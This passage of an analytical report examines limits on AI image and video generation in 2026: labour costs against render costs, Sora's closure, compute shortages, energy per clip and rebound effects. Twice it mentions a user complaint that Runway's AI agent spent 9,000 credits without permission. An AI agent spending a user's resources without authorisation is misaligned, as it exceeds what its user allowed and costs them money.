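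People are also harder to generate convincingly than most other subjects. Runway's participants were right 58 to 65% of the time on clips of faces, hands and human actions, well above their scores on animals and buildings. Microsoft's quiz players also did best on portraits. Viewers probably know more about how people look and move than about any particular building. Runway predicts that video will keep improving rapidly if developers keep scaling data and compute, but its study tested only one model and so provides no evidence for that prediction.

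For long scenes, both compute and data matter. Training on longer clips might prevent the 6.5% loss of image quality late in Chimera's 30-second videos, but the compute needed rises steeply with length. A fixed supply of chips would probably limit progress on this weakness more than on others, unless more efficient forms of attention keep improving.

These detection studies don't test whether characters stay consistent across shots, because people judge each image or clip separately. A character's face can look real in two shots but look like a different person in each. The drift measured within Chimera's long clips doesn't test this either, because it reflects picture quality rather than identity.

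Legible text depends partly on how much compute a developer is willing to use on each clip. MiniMax's H3 uses a second pass to restore fine detail, which suggests that more inference compute can help, but it is hard to say how much without a score for the text itself.

Physics gives the strongest reason to doubt that scale will fix everything. In the 2026 test described earlier, the larger model did better on friction but no better on gravity, so some physical errors may need different data or training methods instead.

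Viewers already miss many AI edits to video. Sarfraz and colleagues used a model to extend real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and viewers caught only 49% of these clips, or 32% when the footage was historical. *FakeParts* (2025) had 80 people judge a mix of real and partly altered videos. They were right 75.3% of the time, but they found obvious changes of style much easier to spot than small areas that a model had filled in. Neither study measured control, meaning whether an edit made the requested change and nothing else, so an edit that went undetected could still have been wrong, for example by putting the wrong jacket on an actor.

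## Has the limit in image and video work moved to creative labour or to generating capacity?

For people who make short films with AI, their own creative labour probably now costs more than generating the clips. But some of that labour goes into retries, and a better model would need fewer. Capacity matters most to people who want cheap or free video, because AI companies have found better-paying uses for their chips. The evidence is thin. It comes from news reports, users' complaints and a few productions whose makers volunteered their numbers.

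### Three views of the limit

One view is that the model is still the limit. People may barely be able to tell generated stills from photographs, but a director needs a particular shot, not just a realistic one. The AI Downside's *The AI Video Squeeze* (2026), a collection of complaints from Reddit, includes one from a user of Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, who kept spending credits because the model failed to keep a silent character silent. Some developers also want larger models. KrASIA reports that Zeng Yan, who heads ByteDance's Seedance video model, pushed for one with at least 200 billion parameters despite disagreement within the team.

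Others say the limit is human taste, story and direction. A film-maker who writes the newsletter creativepossible argues that the effort in AI films has moved from crews and permits to directing and choosing. The audience's taste may matter too. Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood at the other film festival* cites a Gallup poll in which 55% of Americans thought that using AI in creative work makes for worse art. Studios seem to be using it anyway, since Netflix says it has used AI in about 300 titles this year.

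A third view is that people want to generate more than the world's chips can produce. Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google AI Studio, wrote in February 2026 that compute would limit how much AI affects the economy and society, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*.

All three can be true at once. To see which matters most for a given project, you can ask how much its makers would save if one of the limits disappeared.

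### What one short film cost

The director David Bianchi gave unusually complete figures for an AI-generated clip at an industry event in September 2026. Seitz (2026), in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*, reports that it runs for 3 minutes 38 seconds and took 1,200 renders, about $2,500 in credits and over 200 hours of work by a team of four. Bianchi didn't give a wage, so this table assumes $50 an hour:

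| | Total | Per finished second |
|---|---|---|
| Renders | 1,200 | 5.5 |
| Generation | $2,500 | $11 |
| Labour | $10,000 | $46 |

Labour costs four times as much as generation on this assumption, and it would be the larger cost at any wage above $12.50 an hour. Free generation would cut the cost of the clip by 20%, to $10,000, while halving the labour would cut it by 40%.

Bianchi estimates that shooting the same thing with a real crew would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million, at least 120 times as much. So AI has removed most of the old cost, and what's left is mainly people's time. Bianchi had a reason to stress the hours, because he was arguing that AI film-making is hard work. But his 200 hours are believable, since they allow only ten minutes per render to write a prompt, look at the result and decide what to change.

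### How many renders are retries?

Those ten minutes per render can also make a weak model look like a shortage of labour. If five of them go into checking the result and rewriting the prompt, a model that followed directions well enough to need only 600 renders would save $1,250 in generation and 50 hours of work, worth another $2,500. The total cost would fall by 30%, more than if generation were free.

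The other 100 hours would remain, because writing the story and editing the film don't depend on the number of renders. Bianchi's figures don't show the real split between these kinds of work.

Other productions have used far more renders:

| Production | Finished length | Renders | Renders per finished second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi's clip | 218 seconds | 1,200 | 5.5 |
| Scene for a streaming series | 53 seconds | 2,137 | 40 |
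| Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement | about 60 seconds | 70,000 | about 1,170 |

The last two come from Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a report for a group of media companies that includes Netflix and the BBC. In the streaming scene, a visual-effects studio replaced the background behind real footage. It made 87 enlarged versions, three for each shot, so the scene had about 29 shots and needed more than 70 clips for each.

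Model quality alone is unlikely to explain a 200-fold range. A company with a large advertising budget can afford to generate many options and keep the best, clients ask for changes, and some contracts require a minimum number of versions for producers to comment on. A perfect model wouldn't remove any of these renders. The studio's estimate for making the scene with traditional computer graphics also varies threefold, partly because producers ask for changes there too.

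Artists sometimes work out what to make by generating images. *Total Pixel Space*, which won Runway's 2025 AI film festival, is about how many images can exist. Its maker, Adler, spent more than a year on it and generated tens of thousands of images, according to Fortune (2025). A model that produced exactly what Adler asked for on the first try might not have saved much of that time.

A studio that recorded why it rejected each clip could find out how many rejections were due to the model. It would need to separate model failures, such as a character speaking when she shouldn't, from changes in what the client wants, such as moving the scene to night. None of the totals above are broken down this way.

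#### Video made from code

Some newer tools avoid retries by making video differently. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, can write code that draws and animates a video. The user can then change one shot by editing a few lines, whereas a diffusion model may also alter things that were already right. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes a promotional video made this way for $2. The method suits moving graphics, explainers and charts much better than realistic scenes with actors.

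The same column describes a YouTuber who gave GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction. The model researched the subject, wrote the script, generated a cloned voice and a digital presenter, and edited the finished video. These tasks make up much of what people call creative labour, so the labour limit isn't fixed either. But the video was about Astra's own release, which is a much easier assignment than a drama.

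### Queues and prices for video

The clearest shortage of video capacity followed the launch of Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. AI Productivity's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Hit a Wall* reports that free users waited more than two hours for one clip at busy times, while paying users waited 5 to 15 minutes. ByteDance charged about one yuan ($0.14) per second of video. AI Productivity isn't a strong source, but long queues after a popular launch are plausible.

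Even at the shorter wait of ten minutes each, 1,200 renders made one after another would take 200 hours, the same time that all the work on Bianchi's clip took. But a team can start several renders at once and do something else while they run, so the wait is an annoyance for professionals rather than a hard limit.

The AI Downside reports that Runway users complained in August about the company's pricing. One said that a 15-second clip had used 70% of their credits, and another that Runway's AI agent had spent 9,000 credits without permission. Runway had also retired its unlimited plan. These complaints are anecdotal, and a company may drop an unlimited plan to make more money even if it has spare chips.

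Still images show less sign of a capacity shortage. When OpenAI shut down its video product, it kept image generation in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. An image takes far less compute than a clip, so a company can serve many more people with the same chips.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

That video product was Sora, which OpenAI previewed in February 2024. OpenAI launched an improved version with its own app on 30 September 2025, according to its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The app had a million downloads in under five days. OpenAI then restricted the free tier in stages and ended it in January 2026, according to Artvoice's *Sora Is Being Shut Down By OpenAI* (2026). In March the company said it would close Sora, and the app and website went offline on 26 April. Disney dropped its plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license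 more than 200 characters to Sora.

OpenAI told CNN that it shut Sora down because competing demands for compute forced trade-offs on products with high compute costs. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, Tangermann cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, and didn't close Sora because of its bills.

However, people were also losing interest in Sora. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees had been surprised that the company gave Sora so many resources when demand seemed limited.

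Estimates of what Sora cost to run differ by a factor of 15. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts it at about $1 million a day, while the investment-research firm behind Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates $15 million. Sacra also estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took 40 minutes of chip time, which makes it possible to check both totals:

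| Daily cost | Clips a day | Chips running all day |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 770,000 | about 21,000 |
| $15 million | about 11.5 million | about 320,000 |

Even at the launch peak of a million users, the higher total would mean an average of at least 11 clips per user per day, unless outside companies made most of the clips through OpenAI's API. The lower total means one or two clips per user per day, which is much more plausible. On that estimate, Sora used a little over 1% of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

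Closing Sora would therefore have freed few chips by OpenAI's standards. The company seems to have decided that even those were worth more in coding. So the closure is good evidence that video competes with other products for scarce chips, but it doesn't show that people wanted more video than OpenAI could generate.

OpenAI hasn't entirely given up on Sora. In October, it was in talks to hand the model to a new company that would turn it into a professional film tool, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026). The new company's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research. The two sides hadn't agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the new company would get the model's weights. A tool for film-makers would need to serve far fewer people than a free social app, and those users would be more willing to pay for each clip.

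### Most of the reported shortage concerns text agents

Much of the other evidence for a compute shortage in 2026 is about agents that write code or do office work:

| Evidence | Figure | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Text handled by OpenAI's software interface, October 2025 to March 2026 | 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute | text, increasingly agents |
| Availability of Claude's software interface over 90 days to 8 April 2026 | 98.95%, or about 23 hours offline | text agents |
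| Hourly rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, over two months in early 2026 | $2.75 to $4.08 | all uses, video included |
| Kilpatrick's guess about the gap between supply and demand | growing by a single-digit percentage every day | AI compute in general |
| World capacity to run agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold growth | text agents |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic of the world's AI chips, same period | 2.6-fold growth | all uses |

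The first and third rows come from Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The second comes from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which also describes new limits on the coding tools Copilot and Codex. None of these limits applied to images or video, but the rise in chip rents does affect video, because companies that rent Blackwell chips to generate clips pay it too.

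Kilpatrick's guess can't have described a lasting trend. A gap that grew by 1% every day would be 38 times as large after a year, or over 50 million times as large at 5% a day. He probably meant that demand was rising very fast that month. He would have been well placed to see this at Google, but he offered no data.

The capacity figures are estimates of what all the AI chips sold so far could do, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). The 4.6-fold figure assumes that a model already has 262,000 tokens in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Fast memory and fast links between chips help a great deal with that kind of work, and newer chips are much better at both.

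Video models depend more on arithmetic capacity, because they reprocess the whole clip at every denoising step. The 2.6-fold growth in that capacity is therefore probably a better guide to how much video can be generated, assuming video kept its share of the chips. Cutting the number of denoising steps can raise output much more. If a service had 2.6 times the arithmetic capacity and used step distillation to cut its network's work 12.5-fold, it could generate about 32 times as many clips.

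The shortage may continue even though supply is growing fast. The text passing through OpenAI's API grew 2.5-fold in about half a year. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in a year, faster than the world's capacity to run agents is growing. Epoch AI also expects growth in capacity to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised estimated agent capacity per chip 8-fold, but the next upgrade should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

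### How much energy does a clip take?

Electricity is another possible limit on video. A short clip takes a few hundred times as much energy as a text answer, according to figures collected by Carbon Trust:

| Output | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answer | 0.34 Wh | stated by OpenAI's chief executive, method unknown |
| Image | 2.9 Wh | outside study |
| 5.4-second clip | 90 Wh | modelled for a small version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 |
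| Clip made on the visual-effects studio's own computers | about 550 Wh | measured, 794 kWh for 1,450 clips |

The studio's clips took about six times as much energy as the modelled one, but they may not have been less efficient. In Carbon Trust's model, energy grows with the square of the number of frames, and the modelled clip has 81 frames at 15 a second. If the studio's clips were eight seconds long at 24 frames a second, they had 192 frames each, and the same model would predict about 500 Wh for each clip.

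These numbers vary a lot between systems. Simon Willison quotes a test in which a five-second clip from the open model CogVideoX took 700 times as much energy as a high-quality image, compared with about 30 times here. Leading video companies don't publish their own figures, and Carbon Trust got no substantive replies when it asked them for data.

Electricity accounts for little of the price of a render. At 90 to 550 Wh each, Bianchi's 1,200 renders would have used between 108 and 660 kWh. At an assumed 15 cents per kWh, that costs $16 to $99, or at most 4% of what the team paid for credits. Most of the price covers chips, staff and profit. Power still limits capacity, because new datacenters wait a long time for a grid connection. Carbon Trust also reports shortages of memory chips and a waiting list of over a year for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

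### Blinn's law

Computer animation has been through something similar. Blinn's law holds that the time it takes to render a frame stays constant as computers get faster. ("Rendering" here means calculating a picture from a 3D model, without generative AI.) The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* explains why. A studio's deadline and number of computers determine how much time it can spend on each frame. Artists always want to show more than they can render in that time, so they use faster computers to make better pictures instead of finishing earlier.

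If the law holds exactly, the whole benefit of faster hardware goes into quality. With computers 1,000 times as fast, the studio would use 1,000 times as much computation on each frame and wait just as long.

Blinn's own examples don't fit his law very well. He told the Caltech Heritage Project that his animations of the Voyager space probes took 5 to 20 minutes a frame, while some frames in Pixar's films take a couple of hours. That is 6 to 24 times as long on much faster machines, and Pixar also has hundreds or thousands of computers working in parallel. Blinn says it has "even got worse". Pixar's 24,000 processor cores took two years to render *Monsters University*, according to No Film School's *What We Can Learn from Pixar's 24,000-Core Supercomputer*.

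The law is better as a description of how ambitious studios behave than as a measured rule. The examples come mostly from one very rich studio, and people have reason to repeat the most impressive ones. The time per frame also depends on whether you count one processor, one computer or the whole render farm. But all of these cases fit the basic claim that studios use efficiency gains to make better pictures.

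Pixar also used computing power to save labour. For *Inside Out*, new software automatically added the light that the glowing character Joy casts on her surroundings, which artists would otherwise have placed by hand in each scene. Fortune (2015) reports that this made the artists much more efficient, but that the more demanding software forced Pixar to add computing power. A film-maker whose labour costs four times as much as generation has the same incentive today to generate more if that saves people time.

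### Would cheaper clips raise total compute use?

The general name for this is the rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when total use ends up higher than before. Suppose better methods cut the compute and the price of a clip by a factor k, and the number of clips people make then grows by k^e. Total compute changes by a factor of

k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

Whether efficiency gains raise or lower total compute depends on e, which measures how strongly people respond to the price. With a 12.5-fold saving from step distillation and an e of 0.5, people make 3.5 times as many clips and total compute falls by 72%. If e is 1.5, they make 44 times as many and total compute rises 3.5-fold. Nobody has a good estimate of e for video.

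For a team like Bianchi's, e is probably below 1, because someone has to look at every clip. A 12.5-fold price cut would reduce the $2,500 generation bill to $200. For the original $2,500, the team could make 15,000 renders instead of 1,200, but at ten minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours of work. The team would almost certainly make some extra renders and keep most of the savings.

The streaming scene seems to support this. Carbon Trust estimates that making the same scene with traditional computer graphics would have taken 66,000 to 201,000 hours of computer time and at least 16,800 kWh. The studio's computers used 794 kWh on the AI version, and the 687 clips it generated in the cloud might have used another 350 kWh. The studio got a comparable result with much less electricity, and it didn't use all of the savings to make extra versions. The comparison is rough because the traditional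 figures are estimates from similar projects.

The Coca-Cola advertisement shows how a client with enough money and staff can use up the energy savings by asking for more options. If each of its 70,000 clips had used as much energy as one of the studio's clips, the total would have been about 38,000 kWh, which is within the range Carbon Trust gives for traditional graphics in a scene of about the same length.

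The labour limit is also weaker for video that nobody checks carefully, such as clips in a social feed or thousands of versions of an advertisement for different viewers. Agents could remove the limit in professional work too, by generating clips, rejecting the bad ones and showing a person only the best few. An early example is the Runway user whose agent spent 9,000 credits without asking. If agents do most of the choosing, e could rise well above 1.

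Advertising companies already generate a lot of video. IPA's *Dealing with the environmental impact of AI on advertising production* describes a carbon calculator in which users logged nearly 400,000 AI videos in about six months, five times as many as images. Video was by far the largest source of emissions. Because these figures cover only one period, they don't show whether falling prices caused the high use.

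The best evidence for a full rebound comes from text. Text models of a given quality get much cheaper every year, yet companies keep buying more compute to run them. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) that more efficient models aren't reducing the need for compute, because agents call a model many times for each task. The same could happen with video if agents start requesting the clips.

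If the supply of chips stopped growing, total compute couldn't rise to meet demand. Extra demand for clips would lengthen queues and raise prices, and companies would have to choose between video and code, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it chose code even while its supply of chips was still growing.
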